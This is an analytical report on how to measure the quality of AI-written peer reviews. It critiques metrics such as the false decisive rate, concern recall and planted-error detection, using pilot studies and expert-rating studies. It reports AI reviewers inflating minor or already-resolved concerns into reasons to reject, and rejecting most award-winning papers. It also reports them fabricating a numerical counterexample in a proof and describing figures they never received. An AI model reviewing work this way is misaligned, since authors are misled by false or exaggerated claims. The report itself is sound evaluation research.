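Finally, the human gap is an imperfect target. A reviewer who has already decided to reject a paper may justify the low score with objections they would have left out of a favourable review. The area chair also reads the human reviews before deciding, so a long list of weaknesses can help cause a rejection. Both effects widen the human gap without any difference in the papers, and neither applies to AI reviews written after the decision. An AI reviewer whose counts are 9% higher on rejected papers may therefore track the actual flaws as well as human reviewers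 whose counts are 13% higher.

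## Measuring over-escalation

In Jin's pilot, one official concern about Paper A was that its main evaluation metric "lacks formal validation of its estimator", the formula used to calculate the metric from data. The concern was moderate, the area chair considered it resolved, and the conference accepted the paper. The review Opus wrote with the Liang prompt identified the same problem, but stated that the estimator "does not approximate the theoretical quantity it claims to measure". Jin records this version as fatal and decisive, and the review recommended rejection.

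Concern recall counts this as a success because the two concerns match. But the authors would read the human version as a request for one more check and the AI version as a reason to throw out the metric. Unless the estimator is wrong, the AI review has over-escalated, meaning it treated a real but non-blocking concern as a reason to reject.

### How the rates work

Jin's main measure of over-escalation uses only accepted papers:

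false decisive rate = (decisive flags − excused flags) / all AI concerns

A flag is excused when the area chair considered the concern resolved but the fix is missing from the PDF the AI read. In a simplified match graph for Paper A, three of the six AI concerns carry decisive flags and Jin excuses one of them, so the rate is (3 − 1)/6, or 33%. The fuller case study of the same paper has flags on all six concerns and gives the rate as 100%, though excusing the same flag there would make it 83%. These differences show that figures for single papers are fragile.

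The denominator contains all the AI's concerns, not just the flagged ones. Jin abbreviates the measure as FDR, which is confusing because statisticians use FDR for the false discovery rate, the share of positive findings that are false. Here, the false discovery rate would be the share of flags that are false. It would be close to 100% for any reviewer, because every flag on an accepted paper counts as false unless it is excused.

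The false decisive rate also pools the concerns from all accepted papers, so a review with twenty concerns counts four times as much as a review with five. This doesn't happen with concern recall, which is an average over papers.

A narrower measure looks only at problems the authors have already fixed. Among matches between an AI concern and a resolved official concern whose fix is visible in the PDF,

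resolved-escalation rate = matches in which the AI concern is major or fatal / all such matches

On Paper B, for example, a human reviewer wrote that the scaffolding (the software around the tested models) "may be unfamiliar to some models", and the area chair considered the point resolved. The review Opus wrote with the Liang prompt called the same issue a fundamental confound and treated it as decisive. This rate uses severity instead of the decisive flag, and it includes partial matches, so some of the "escalated" concerns may be about a part of the problem the authors didn't fix.

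Neither rate works on rejected papers, where some flags are right. For those, Jin uses

decisive precision = decisive flags that match a decisive blocker / all decisive flags

### Results from the pilot

| Configuration | False decisive rate, accepted papers | Concerns flagged, rejected papers | Resolved-escalation rate | Decisive precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, GPT-4o | 55% | 60% | 70% | 36% |
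| Liang prompt, Opus | 49% | 52% | 63% | 33% |
| OpenAIReview, Opus | 37% | 40% | 62% | 17% |
| AI Scientist, Opus | 36% | 37% | 60% | 36% |
| Liang prompt, GPT-4o | 25% | 34% | 61% | 32% |
| MARG, GPT-4o | 10% | 21% | 34% | 18% |

The false decisive rates range from 10% to 55%, but each has a wide margin of error because it is based on only 24 accepted papers. Depending on the run, the 95% intervals span 39% to 61% for the Liang prompt on Opus and 0% to 23% for MARG, so the highest and lowest rates differ reliably, but rates in neighbouring rows may not. The resolved-escalation rates are even less certain because few matches qualify, and OpenAIReview's interval runs from 31% to 100%.

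Like the Liang prompt on Opus, the AI Scientist's reviewer on Opus has a nearly flat profile. It presents 36% of its concerns about accepted papers as reasons to reject, and 37% of its concerns about rejected ones. The real profiles are probably even flatter, because Jin subtracts the excused flags on accepted papers but counts every flag on rejected ones. Only MARG's share roughly doubles, from 10% on accepted papers to 21% on rejected ones.

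At best, 36% of the decisive flags on rejected papers match a decisive blocker. For the Liang prompt on Opus, 33% match a decisive blocker, about 27% match nothing in the official record, and the remaining flags, roughly 40%, match concerns that the human reviewers raised but the area chair did not treat as grounds for rejection. OpenAIReview has a different problem, since 61% of its flags match no official concern.

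A reviewer that flags this many concerns cannot get a perfect score. The Liang prompt on Opus flags about 5.3 concerns per rejected paper, while the area chairs identified about 3.3 blockers. Even if it flagged each blocker exactly once, its precision would be only 63%.

The flags seem to carry some information about which concerns matter within a paper. Based on its recall, roughly 22% of all the concerns that the Liang prompt on Opus raises on rejected papers match a blocker, compared with 33% of the flagged ones. For the AI Scientist's reviewer on Opus, the figures are about 19% and 36%. These are rough estimates, and the gaps would be smaller if several AI concerns often match the same blocker. So these two reviewers' flags give some indication of which concerns are the worst in a given paper, but very little indication of whether those concerns are bad enough to reject it.

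Paper F shows how over-escalation can spoil an otherwise good review. The AI Scientist's reviewer, running on Opus, found 64% of the official concerns, well above its average of 42% on accepted papers, and only a quarter of its own concerns matched no official concern. It still recommended rejecting the paper, which the conference had accepted. Jin blames the severity ratings, because the reviewer escalated a minor presentation issue and underrated a major concern about the methods.

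Underrating a concern should have helped the paper, though, so it can't explain the rejection. The cause must be either the escalated issue or concerns, such as limited novelty, that the AI rated about as severely as the human reviewers did. If those shared concerns led to the rejection, the AI and the reviewers agreed on how severe they were but disagreed on whether they outweighed the paper's strengths. Comparing severities one concern at a time wouldn't reveal that disagreement.

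### Concern dilution

Concern dilution occurs when a reviewer lowers its false decisive rate by adding minor concerns. The rate falls because its denominator includes every concern. Suppose a review of an accepted paper raises four concerns and wrongly marks two as decisive, for a rate of 50%. Adding sixteen comments about typos and axis labels lowers the rate to 10%, but the review still contains the same two false reasons to reject the paper, and the authors have to find them in a longer list.

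MARG and the Liang prompt on GPT-4o differ less in false reasons to reject per paper than in over-escalation rate. MARG's rate is 10% and the Liang prompt's is 25%, but MARG raises 10.8 concerns per accepted paper and the Liang prompt raises 5.3. An accepted paper therefore gets an average of 0.10 × 10.8 = 1.1 false reasons to reject from MARG and 0.25 × 5.3 = 1.3 from the Liang prompt, a difference of about one for every four papers.

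Jin corrects for length by keeping only each review's *K* most severe concerns and breaking ties in favor of flagged ones. The table below gives the rate for *K* = 3 and the number of false flags per paper, which is the product of the two columns before it.

| Configuration | Concerns per accepted paper | False decisive rate | False flags per accepted paper | False decisive rate, top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
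| Liang prompt, Opus | 11.1 | 49% | 5.4 | 91% |
| AI Scientist, Opus | 11.7 | 36% | 4.2 | 90% |
| OpenAIReview, Opus | 7.5 | 37% | 2.8 | 70% |
| AI Scientist, GPT-4o | 4.7 | 55% | 2.6 | 78% |
| Liang prompt, GPT-4o | 5.3 | 25% | 1.3 | 38% |
| MARG, GPT-4o | 10.8 | 10% | 1.1 | 28% |

Among the top three concerns, MARG's rate rises to 28%, against 38% for the Liang prompt on GPT-4o, so the gap narrows from 15 points to 10. The Liang prompt on Opus reaches 91%, so an author who reads only the three most serious points in one of its reviews will nearly always find three reasons to reject, even if the paper is good enough to accept.

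Short reviews can also raise the false decisive rate. The AI Scientist's reviewer on GPT-4o has the highest rate of the six, partly because its reviews are short. But it gives fewer false reasons to reject than the same method on Opus or the Liang prompt on Opus.

All six configurations have a higher rate in the top three than in the full review. This is almost guaranteed, because flagged concerns tend to be the severe ones and the tie-break also puts them first. A higher rate at small *K* is therefore not, by itself, evidence of dilution. Jin describes the rise in MARG's rate as the opposite of what happens with the Liang prompt and the AI Scientist's reviewer on Opus, whose rates fall as *K* grows, but MARG's rate rises as *K* shrinks, which is the same pattern.

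When a reviewer makes only a few flags, the top-three rate is also roughly the number of false flags per paper divided by three. For MARG that would be 36%, a little above the actual 28%. The number of false flags per paper is easier to understand and doesn't require choosing *K*, so it would be good to report alongside the rate. Top-three rates are more useful when readers will see only part of a review, such as a summary for area chairs.

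### Why a low rate is not enough

A reviewer that never gives a reason to reject has a perfect false decisive rate of zero, but it is useless for finding the flaws that should keep a paper out. Its decisive precision doesn't help either, because it is undefined (0/0). An evaluator should therefore always report the false decisive rate together with the recall of decisive blockers on rejected papers. For example, MARG has the lowest false decisive rate, but it finds fewer than half as many blockers as the Liang prompt on Opus.

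These two measures still have a loophole, because blocker recall doesn't depend on flags. A reviewer could list thirty possible problems with every paper, flag none as decisive, and get a perfect false decisive rate along with high blocker recall. The evaluator can prevent this by counting a blocker as found only if the matching AI concern is flagged as decisive.

Jin doesn't report this stricter recall, but the published averages allow a rough estimate. MARG flags about 2.0 concerns per rejected paper, and 18% of those flags match a blocker, which gives 0.36 flagged blockers out of 3.3.

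| Configuration | False decisive rate | Blockers found | Blockers found and flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang prompt, Opus | 49% | 68% | 53% |
| AI Scientist, Opus | 36% | 65% | 46% |
| AI Scientist, GPT-4o | 55% | 37% | 31% |
| OpenAIReview, Opus | 37% | 22% | 19% |
| Liang prompt, GPT-4o | 25% | 26% | 17% |
| MARG, GPT-4o | 10% | 31% | 11% |

MARG apparently presents only about a third of the blockers it finds as reasons to reject. It seems to flag few problems of any kind, including important ones. The AI Scientist's reviewer on Opus looks best overall, because it comes close to the Liang prompt on blockers and has a lower false decisive rate. The same reviewer does worse on GPT-4o than on Opus in all three columns.

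### Zero blockers by construction

The false decisive rate assumes that accepted papers have no decisive blockers. Jin's guidelines state that their count is zero "by construction", so this is part of the definition, not a finding from the pilot. If an area chair overlooks a fatal error and accepts the paper, an AI reviewer's correct report of that error counts as false.

This could happen fairly often at a real conference, where a second committee would reject about half of the accepted papers. It should be less common in the pilot, because Jin required clear decisions, and 15 of the 24 accepted papers were talks or spotlights. Some of the nine posters were probably still borderline.

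Jin accepts that area chairs' decisions are noisy, but argues that a judgment made after the reviews, rebuttal and discussion is the best available guide to how much each concern mattered. Jin also states that accepted papers may have serious weaknesses and that the rate is relative to the official rationale. This is a fair defence of using the measure to compare AI reviewers, but a less convincing defence of the word "false".

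The rate also gives equal weight to flags on very different kinds of concern. The area chair may have dismissed a concern, considered it fixed, or agreed that it was a real limitation but thought the paper's strengths outweighed it. A reviewer who treats a limitation the area chair acknowledged as a reason to reject has made a debatable judgment, but a reviewer who treats a fixed problem as a reason to reject has misread the paper.

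Many flags are on unmatched concerns, meaning ones that no official reviewer raised. The Liang prompt on Opus flagged 11 concerns on Paper E, an accepted spotlight. Its flag rate was 69%, which implies 16 concerns in total. Thirteen of those were unmatched, so at least eight of the 11 flags were on unmatched concerns. These concerns may be exaggerated or wrong, but they may also be serious problems that the human reviewers missed. Flagging one counts as over-escalation only if someone checks that the concern is real and not serious enough to block the paper. Since the match graph already records the matches and how the area chair treated each concern, an evaluator could report false flags separately for fixed, dismissed, accepted and unmatched concerns.

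The pilot also lacks a human baseline, which would help because human reviewers, too, recommend rejecting papers that are later accepted. If four reviewers each list five different weaknesses in an accepted paper, and one of them recommends rejection for two of those reasons, the human false decisive rate for that paper is 2/20, or 10%, the same as MARG's. A rate of 49% is surely bad, but without real human figures it is hard to say whether 25% is.

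### Where the decisive flags come from

None of the four systems attaches a decisive flag to its concerns. A language model infers the flags from the review, and Jin tells it to give priority to structural cues, such as a heading or a low score, over the strength of the wording. One example for each system, all from reviews of the same paper on the safety of web agents, shows how much this depends on format:

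| System | Cues in the review | Severity | Decisive flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang prompt | The concern is under "Potential reasons for rejection" | Major | Yes |
| AI Scientist | It is the first weakness listed, the scores are low and the stated decision is to reject | Fatal | Yes |
| OpenAIReview | The review calls a reported score "mathematically impossible" | Fatal | Yes |
| MARG | The review is positive overall and has no language about rejection | Moderate | No |

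The Liang prompt tells the model to include reasons for rejection in every review, even if the paper is excellent. A model that follows this instruction will supply some, and the extraction will probably flag them, so the false decisive rate partly reflects the prompt. The same could happen with the ICLR 2027 review form that Guo used, because it has a "Critical Weaknesses" section.

The rate also depends on the model. With the same prompt, and therefore the same heading, the rate is 49% for Opus and 25% for GPT-4o. Comparisons between models with the same prompt are safer than comparisons between systems with different formats, because the heading can't explain the difference.

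The false decisive rate of the AI Scientist's reviewer also depends partly on its verdicts, although Jin presents the rate as unaffected by how one infers a review's recommendation. The reviewer's stated decision is one of the cues for flagging its concerns as decisive. If it rejects a paper, its concerns are more likely to be flagged, so a reviewer that rejects many papers will tend to have a high false decisive rate even if it words its individual criticisms mildly.

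In the pilot, ranking the six configurations from highest to lowest accuracy on accepted papers gives nearly the same order as ranking them from lowest to highest false decisive rate (the rank correlation is 0.89). Some agreement is expected, because a reviewer that exaggerates problems will also reject good papers. The verdict may also influence the flags, and with six configurations and shared cues, the data can't separate the two explanations.

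Jin relies on recurring patterns, such as the flat profiles, rather than exact rates. This works when the label errors are random. It works less well when an extraction rule adds flags for the same reason on every paper, because those flags would themselves make a profile look flat.

Inferring the weight of criticisms from their text can also make a reviewer seem harsher than its own ratings imply. In Guo's experiment with critiques stripped of their scores and recommendations, Claude Opus 4.6 also rated its own critiques of 79 papers. It favoured accepting 28% of the papers, compared with 65% in its original reviews. For the 22 papers it could also see while rating the critiques, it favoured accepting 64%, compared with 82% in its original reviews.

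A better approach is to ask every AI reviewer, in the same words, to label each concern as a reason to reject or not in a separate field. This would change the prompt and might change the review slightly, but the labels would no longer depend on headings or on another model's reading of the tone.

### Order and weight

Phan and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict the pilot. They tested whether reviews put critical flaws before minor ones and found that human reviewers and all five AI systems did so almost perfectly.

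For each valid flaw in a review, their prioritisation score divides a weight *w* (2 for a critical flaw, 1 for a minor one) by a discount that grows with the flaw's position *p*:

score = Σ *w* / log₂(*p* + 1)

They then divide this by the score of the best possible order, so a review that lists all its critical flaws first gets 1. Human reviews averaged 0.975, and the AI systems ranged from 0.967 to 0.984. Phan and colleagues suggest that putting critical flaws first may be nearly universal.

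These scores are less impressive than they look, because even a bad order scores high. For a review with three critical and three minor flaws, the best order scores 5.44. The worst order, with all the minor flaws first, scores 4.48, or 82% of the best. A random order would average about 91%. So 0.975 is better than chance for such a review, but random and perfect orders are only about nine percentage points apart, which leaves little room to tell reviewers apart. A review that contains only one kind of flaw automatically gets 1.

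The score also measures something different from the false decisive rate. It depends only on the order in which a review lists the flaws, and a separate model, acting as judge, rates their severity. A review that lists flaws from most to least serious but calls all of them fatal, even the axis labels, would get a perfect score, although by Jin's measure it would be about as over-escalated as a review can be.

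In Jin's figures for rejected papers, the three most severe concerns from the Liang prompt on Opus cover 35% of the blockers, half of what its full list of about ten concerns covers, so the prompt ranks concerns by severity quite well. But on accepted papers, 91% of its top three concerns are false reasons to reject.

### Changing the model

With the Liang prompt, switching from Opus to GPT-4o lowers the false decisive rate from 49% to 25%. With the AI Scientist's reviewer, the same switch raises it from 36% to 55%. An evaluator therefore can't say that one model over-escalates more than another without naming the prompt. The 95% intervals for each pair just about touch, so the reversal is probably real but not certain.

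Part of the contrast comes from the denominator, because GPT-4o writes about half as many concerns as Opus with either prompt. GPT-4o also raises fewer false flags per accepted paper than Opus, 1.3 versus 5.4 with the Liang prompt and 2.6 versus 4.2 with the AI Scientist's reviewer.

They would also miss more real blockers. On Paper H, which the conference rejected, Opus with the Liang prompt found all three decisive blockers in every run, while GPT-4o with the same prompt found none and treated a problem of substance as one of clarity.

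Both models are now old. Jin ran the reviews between February and April 2026, and Anthropic has since released several newer versions of Opus. The evidence on newer models doesn't include a false decisive rate, but some of it covers how those models weight their criticisms.

The most encouraging results come from Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), who ran OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*. From 74 ICLR and NeurIPS papers, they formed pairs of a stronger and a weaker paper, based on citations, awards, review scores or a combination of these. They measured how often the weaker paper drew more comments of a given severity, counting ties as half, so chance is 50%.

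| Model | Major comments | Moderate comments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59% | 86% |

This is much better than a flat profile, but the test is easier than Jin's. The papers come from opposite ends of the quality range, and they date from 2021 and 2022, so the models' training data may show which ones became famous. A high score also doesn't rule out over-escalation. A reviewer that makes five major comments on every strong paper and eight on every weak one would score 100%, even if the strong papers deserved none.

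Nguyen and colleagues also opened OpenAIReview, running on Claude Opus 4.6, to the public and used a language model to sort the 283 comments that users voted down. The model classified 49 as valid but trivial and 43 as unreasonable requests for detail. This fits the AAAI-26 survey, in which respondents found that AI reviews overemphasised minor issues. However, only 2.5% of OpenAIReview's comments received any vote.

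Guo's results from November 2026 are less encouraging. They include reviews of papers that won awards at conferences in 2025 and 2026, excluding any that the model recognised. GPT-6.1 Sol recommended rejecting 16 of 20 and GPT-6 Astra 18 of 20. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 7 of 12, Claude Fable 5.2 rejected 5 of 10, and Gemini 4 Argon rejected 6 of 16. Most of these were presumably weak rejections, since the models almost never used the lowest rating. The prompt also included a reminder that most submissions are not accepted. Still, a reviewer that rejects most award-winning papers is very likely giving some of their flaws too much weight.

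One of the award winners, an outstanding paper at ICML 2026, lets us directly compare how models weigh the same concern. GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 all pointed out the same discrepancy between the paper's abstract and a later section. Two rated the paper a clear acceptance, one a weak acceptance and one a weak rejection. Guo recommends using the models to find possible problems and rank papers, and letting people decide how much each problem matters.

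## Testing whether the concerns are right

In the worked example of matching, the AI review warned about leaked test data. No human reviewer had raised this concern, so it counted as unmatched whether or not it was correct. The main objection to matching is that it rewards an AI review for repeating what human reviewers said and treats correct new criticism as an error.

Human reviews do leave a lot out. *CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke et al., 2026) sorted the comments on 3,900 ICLR and NeurIPS papers into 23 subcategories, such as the originality of the method and the clarity of the writing. A single reviewer covered about five subcategories, and all of a paper's reviewers together covered about nine. AI comments scored systematically lower in categories where the human reviews had no comments to compare them with.

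Older measures that count shared wording reward imitation the most. One of these, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share. By this measure, Llama 3.3 70B scored 1.3 points above the human baseline and GPT-5.2 scored 5.1 points below it. When a model compared the content of the reviews instead, GPT-5.2 scored well above the human baseline and Llama below it. Matching concerns by content avoids rewarding shared wording, but it still gives no credit for a good point that every human reviewer missed.

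### The audit of unmatched concerns

In Jin's pilot, 42% to 83% of the AI concerns on accepted papers, depending on the configuration, matched none raised by the human reviewers. To test whether such unmatched concerns are wrong, two annotators independently rated 200 of them. They disagreed on 19, which a person then settled. Jin concludes that many of the 200 were legitimate.

This reply to the objection is reasonable, but the evidence for it is limited. Jin doesn't report what share of the 200 concerns were legitimate, and they came from a different AI reviewer, so the paper calls their relevance to the four systems in the pilot "only suggestive". The share matters a lot because OpenAIReview raised about six unmatched concerns per accepted paper. If 90% of those were legitimate, an author would get a wrong one in roughly every second review, but if only 60% were, each review would contain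 two or three wrong ones.

Two unmatched concerns about Paper C, an accepted spotlight, show how different such concerns can be. The first, from OpenAIReview, was that the proof of a supplementary lemma contained an algebraic error. It included a numerical counterexample in which a variance had two conflicting values, 380.5 and 37.5. Jin records the concern as fatal and calls the counterexample fabricated. The second, from the Liang prompt on Opus, was whether the method would still work over longer horizons. The human reviewers hadn't mentioned this, but it is plausible advice. Both concerns count equally toward the unmatched rate, though the first could have the authors looking for days for an error that isn't there.

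Jin tries to separate the two kinds by counting unmatched concerns on accepted papers as harmful if they are major or fatal. But this tests severity rather than correctness, so a serious flaw that only the AI noticed would count as harmful, while a false claim about a minor point would not. Even for Paper C, the reason given is that no reviewer or area chair had identified the error, and human reviewers can miss a mistake in a supplementary lemma. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, some incorrect proofs were found by only one of the two committees. The only way to find out whether the error is real is to work through the algebra, which shouldn't take long when the claim comes with numbers.

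### Asking scientists in the same field

Kim and colleagues did this kind of checking on a much larger scale. They had 45 scientists from 25 institutions rate all 2,960 concerns in the human and AI reviews of 82 papers, 73 of them from *Nature Communications*. The papers cover the physical, biological and health sciences, and each scientist rated only reviews of papers in their own subfield. The AI reviewers read the same pre-review versions of the papers as the journals' reviewers did.

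The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each ran as an agent that could open the supplementary files, run the authors' code and search the web, with the journals' sites blocked.

The scientists rated each concern in up to three steps. They first decided whether it was correct and clearly stated. If so, they rated it significant, marginally significant or not significant. If it was at least marginally significant, they judged whether the review gave enough evidence for it. A concern is "fully positive" if it is correct, significant and well supported. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

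| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human, but their correct concerns were more significant. GPT-5.2's lead over the best human in the last column is statistically significant, with a 95% interval of 3 to 20 percentage points. Claude and Gemini scored too close to the best human to tell which is better. All three clearly beat the worst human on fully positive concerns, but did not clearly do so on correctness alone.

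In their overall assessments, the scientists rated GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human one 49% of the time, compared with 30% to 32% for the other two models.

### How far the scientists agreed

For 27 of the papers, a second scientist rated the same 908 concerns. The two agreed on correctness 86% of the time, on significance 60%, and on evidence 88%.

The agreement figure for correctness is less reassuring than it looks, because the scientists considered most concerns correct and would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. If both scientists called the same share of concerns incorrect, the reported kappa of 0.28 implies that when one called a concern incorrect, the other agreed only about a third of the time. By the same calculation, the other agreed about half the time for AI concerns and a fifth of the time for human ones.

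Kim and colleagues prefer another statistic, Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to such lopsided ratings and gives 0.82. The scientists agreed that most concerns were correct but often disagreed about which ones weren't, so the averages in the table are more trustworthy than the label on any single concern.

The scientists also knew which reviews came from an AI, since these were labeled on the rating sheets. This could have made them harsher or more lenient.

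### Five concerns against nine

Kim and colleagues limited each AI review to five concerns. The AI reviews averaged 4.2 concerns, while the human reviews, which had no limit, averaged 8.8. The researchers describe the cap as a stricter bar for the AI reviewers, but it probably helped them too. The prompt asked only for significant issues, while human reviewers also list typos and small suggestions, which lower the average significance of their concerns.

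The totals show a different result from the percentages. The best human reviewers received 544 fully positive ratings and GPT-5.2 received 259. (Papers with two raters count twice in both totals.) On average, an author therefore got about twice as many fully positive concerns from the best human reviewer as from GPT-5.2, but also more concerns that were less useful.

A later test suggests that longer AI reviews needn't be worse, but the language model that rated them seems far too generous. When Kim and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's limit from 5 to 15 concerns per review, the average review grew from 3.6 to 7.4 concerns, and the share rated fully positive stayed at about 95%. In the same benchmark, 89% of GPT-5.2's concerns were rated fully positive, compared with 60% when scientists did the rating. The benchmark used new reviews rather than the ones the scientists had rated, but that is unlikely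 to explain such a large gap. However, the models that Kim and colleagues tested as judges agreed with the scientists about as often as the scientists agreed with each other.

### Recurring weaknesses

The scientists could also comment freely, and Kim and colleagues sorted 260 of their comments into 16 weaknesses of the AI reviewers. These were the most common:

| Weakness | Comments |
|---|---|
| Ignoring what is normal in the field | 54 |
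| Harsh or out-of-scope demands | 46 |
| Calling something missing that is in the paper | 37 |
| Repeating what the other AI reviewers raised | 28 |
| Vague or wordy criticism | 24 |

The first two weaknesses are mostly about how much weight a criticism deserves. GPT-5.2, for example, criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail to reproduce its analysis. The scientist agreed that the details were missing, but explained that CERN keeps them internally and doesn't expect authors to release them. The AI reviewers' tendency to inflate minor issues fits the over-escalation in Jin's pilot and the complaints in the AAAI-26 survey. Testing only whether concerns are correct would miss much of this tendency.

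The third weakness is a factual error. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a paper on air quality hadn't corrected for a known bias in its climate models, but the paper described the correction over several lines and gave the equation.

Another 132 comments praised the AI reviewers, most often for checking statistics (45) and reading the authors' code (28). One scientist was impressed that an AI reviewer had looked at the code, and admitted that they don't regularly do so themselves because it takes too long. Concerns found by reading code are especially likely to have no match in the human reviews, since few human reviewers read it.

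The study's one large gap is that it can't test whether AI reviews separate good papers from bad ones, because the journals published all 82 papers. A reviewer that found four or five sound, significant concerns in every paper would do very well in this study, even if it found no more of them in papers that deserved rejection.

### Two yardsticks for matching

Kim and colleagues also matched the concerns, which makes it possible to check how informative a match is. A GPT-5.4 judge decided whether two concerns made the same criticism of the same part of a paper. It agreed with human labels on 93% of 164 pairs, and the researchers adjusted their results for its errors.

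One human reviewer raised 26% of the concerns in another's review. A single AI reviewer raised 27%, with a list about half as long, and the three AI reviewers together raised 46%. The single AI reviewer's recall was therefore about the same as a human's, although 27% would look poor without that comparison.

Concern recall therefore needs a human baseline from the same papers. The best configurations in Jin's pilot reached 44% recall, but that figure can't be compared with this 26%, because the pilot's official concerns come from several reviewers combined and the matching rules differ. An evaluator can get a baseline by setting aside one human review and matching both it and the AI review against the others. If the two reviews raise different numbers of concerns, their recall figures also need the correction described earlier.

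The second yardstick involves the 26% of AI concerns that no human reviewer raised. The scientists rated 82% of these as correct, compared with 84% of the matched ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the concerns rated correct, 58% of the unmatched ones were highly significant, compared with 64% of the matched ones. An evaluator who counted every unmatched concern as an error would be wrong about four times out of five.

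AI concerns can also be wrong when they match a human reviewer's. About 16% of matched concerns were incorrect, and because matched concerns outnumber unmatched ones by nearly three to one, they made up roughly 70% of all incorrect AI concerns.

The 82% shouldn't be generalized to other AI reviewers, though, because the models in this study were warned that experts would check every claim and told to leave out anything uncertain. OpenAIReview had different instructions in the pilot, and 83% of its concerns on accepted papers were unmatched. Someone would have to rate a sample of these unmatched concerns to estimate how many are right.

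### Planting errors

An evaluator can avoid depending on human reviews by putting errors into a paper and checking whether the AI reviewer finds them. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 ICLR 2026 manuscripts and left the contradicting evidence in place so that a careful reader could find each one. In one type of error, the abstract reports a 2.5-fold speed-up while the results section still gives 2.25. In another, the text says that accuracy falls as a model gets deeper, although the tables show it rising.

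The two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of the errors. An added instruction to cross-check numbers, tables and figures raised this to 22.2%. Both are older open-weight models, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the differences between types of error are a good reason to report each type separately. With the ordinary prompt and no figures, Pixtral-Large found 67% of the invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" result with *p* = 0.08. It found 36% of the numeric contradictions, compared with 1% for Qwen, and neither model found any reversed trends.

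Planted errors are especially useful because the evaluator knows the right answer. A reviewer can't score well by sounding like a human, and it still gets credit for a point that the original reviewers missed.

However, the test covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Most of Alharbi's planted errors are small contradictions within the text, whereas area chairs often reject papers for missing comparisons or limited novelty, which are hard to plant. FLAWS, a benchmark that Kim and colleagues describe, comes closer to testing for decisive flaws because each of its 713 planted errors invalidates a claim in the paper.

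Detection rates also don't show whether the rest of a review is right. As with concern recall, an AI reviewer can raise its rate by listing more errors. The evaluator should therefore have someone check the other errors the AI reports, and also run the AI on the unaltered papers to count false alarms. A human baseline would help too. Alharbi didn't give the altered manuscripts to human reviewers, so it isn't clear how bad 12% is.

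A related test for fabrication is to withhold part of a paper from the model. In half of Alharbi's text-only reviews, the models described figures they hadn't received. Deng and colleagues also gave their models only text, but found fewer than 0.05 comments about figures per paper. The review form may explain the difference. Alharbi's had a field for criticism of figures and tables, which may have led the models to write some even though they were supposed to write "not assessable" if they had no figures.

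### Checking the premises

In *ReviewScore*, Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025) test whether a criticism rests on true statements. They call a weakness misinformed if it is incorrect or has a false premise, and a question misinformed if the reviewed paper already answers it.

The first concern in the invented review at the start of this report is that the paper compares its rule only with random selection and so can't support its main claim. One premise is that the paper contains no other comparison, which anyone can check. Another is that two standard methods exist. The reviewer also assumes, without saying so, that a claim of this kind needs a comparison with standard methods.

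To find such premises, a language model rewrites the criticism as a list of premises and a conclusion, then translates them into formal logic. A solver checks that the conclusion follows, and the model checks that the rewritten argument preserves the reviewer's meaning. If either check fails, the model tries again. Raters then score each premise from 1 to 5. In the stricter version of the test, an argument counts as misinformed if any premise scores 1 or 2.

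Fifteen graduate students spent 244 hours applying this to 657 points from human reviews of 40 ICLR papers. They found that 15.2% of the weaknesses and 26.4% of the questions were misinformed. Official concerns are therefore far from a perfect answer key. The 15.2% rate for weaknesses is close to the 14% to 18% of AI concerns that scientists rejected in the study by Kim and colleagues, although the fields and criteria differ.

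Premise checking should work well for misreadings, like the claim about the missing bias correction. It can't measure a criticism's importance, since even the minor complaint about small axis labels rests on a true premise. It also can't find flaws that a review fails to mention. It still needs people, because Ryu and colleagues found only moderate agreement between human raters and the eight models they tested (kappa of 0.3 to 0.4). The models did better when they judged premises one at a time than when they judged a whole weakness.

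### Filtering the human reviews

Deng and colleagues keep human reviews as the standard but try to correct for their gaps and errors. They score an AI review only in the subcategories that at least one human reviewer covered. They also look for comments that another reviewer or the paper's authors disputed, use the meta-review to decide who was right, and drop the comments judged wrong.

In 76% of the papers, the filter found at least one review comment that was wrong according to both the authors and the meta-review.

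PhD students checked the filter's results for 50 papers. The filter was right 81% of the time in disputes between reviewers, but only 67% of the time in disputes with authors. The second figure was 80% for accepted papers and 50% for rejected ones, where an evaluator most needs to know which objections were sound. Deng and colleagues explain that a negative meta-review often doesn't address the specific point in dispute, and that the students then tended to side with the reviewer.

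A language model then compares the AI comments in each category with the remaining human ones and scores their "correctness" from 1 to 5. Human reviewers averaged 3.55, GPT-5.2 3.91, Gemini 3 Pro 3.69 and Llama 3.3 70B 3.30. But this score still measures agreement with humans. Although AI reviewers aren't penalised for covering a new category, they can be penalised for making a new point in a category that humans also covered. For example, if the human comments on a paper's experiments ask only for more datasets, a correct warning about leaked test data could fall into the same category and get a low score. The method also can't remove a human error that nobody disputed.

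### When AI reviewers agree with each other

Concerns that several AI reviewers raise independently still need checking, because AI reviewers agree with each other much more than people do. Kim and colleagues compared every concern in one review with every concern in another review of the same paper. About 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers made the same criticism, compared with about 3% of the pairs from two humans.

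Part of the gap comes from list length. If 26% of a reviewer's concerns each have one counterpart in a list of 8.8, then 26/8.8, or about 3%, of all pairs match. With lists of 4.2 concerns, the same level of agreement would give 6%. The AI figure is still more than three times that. The identical prompts probably also contributed, since all three models received the same criteria in the same order of priority.

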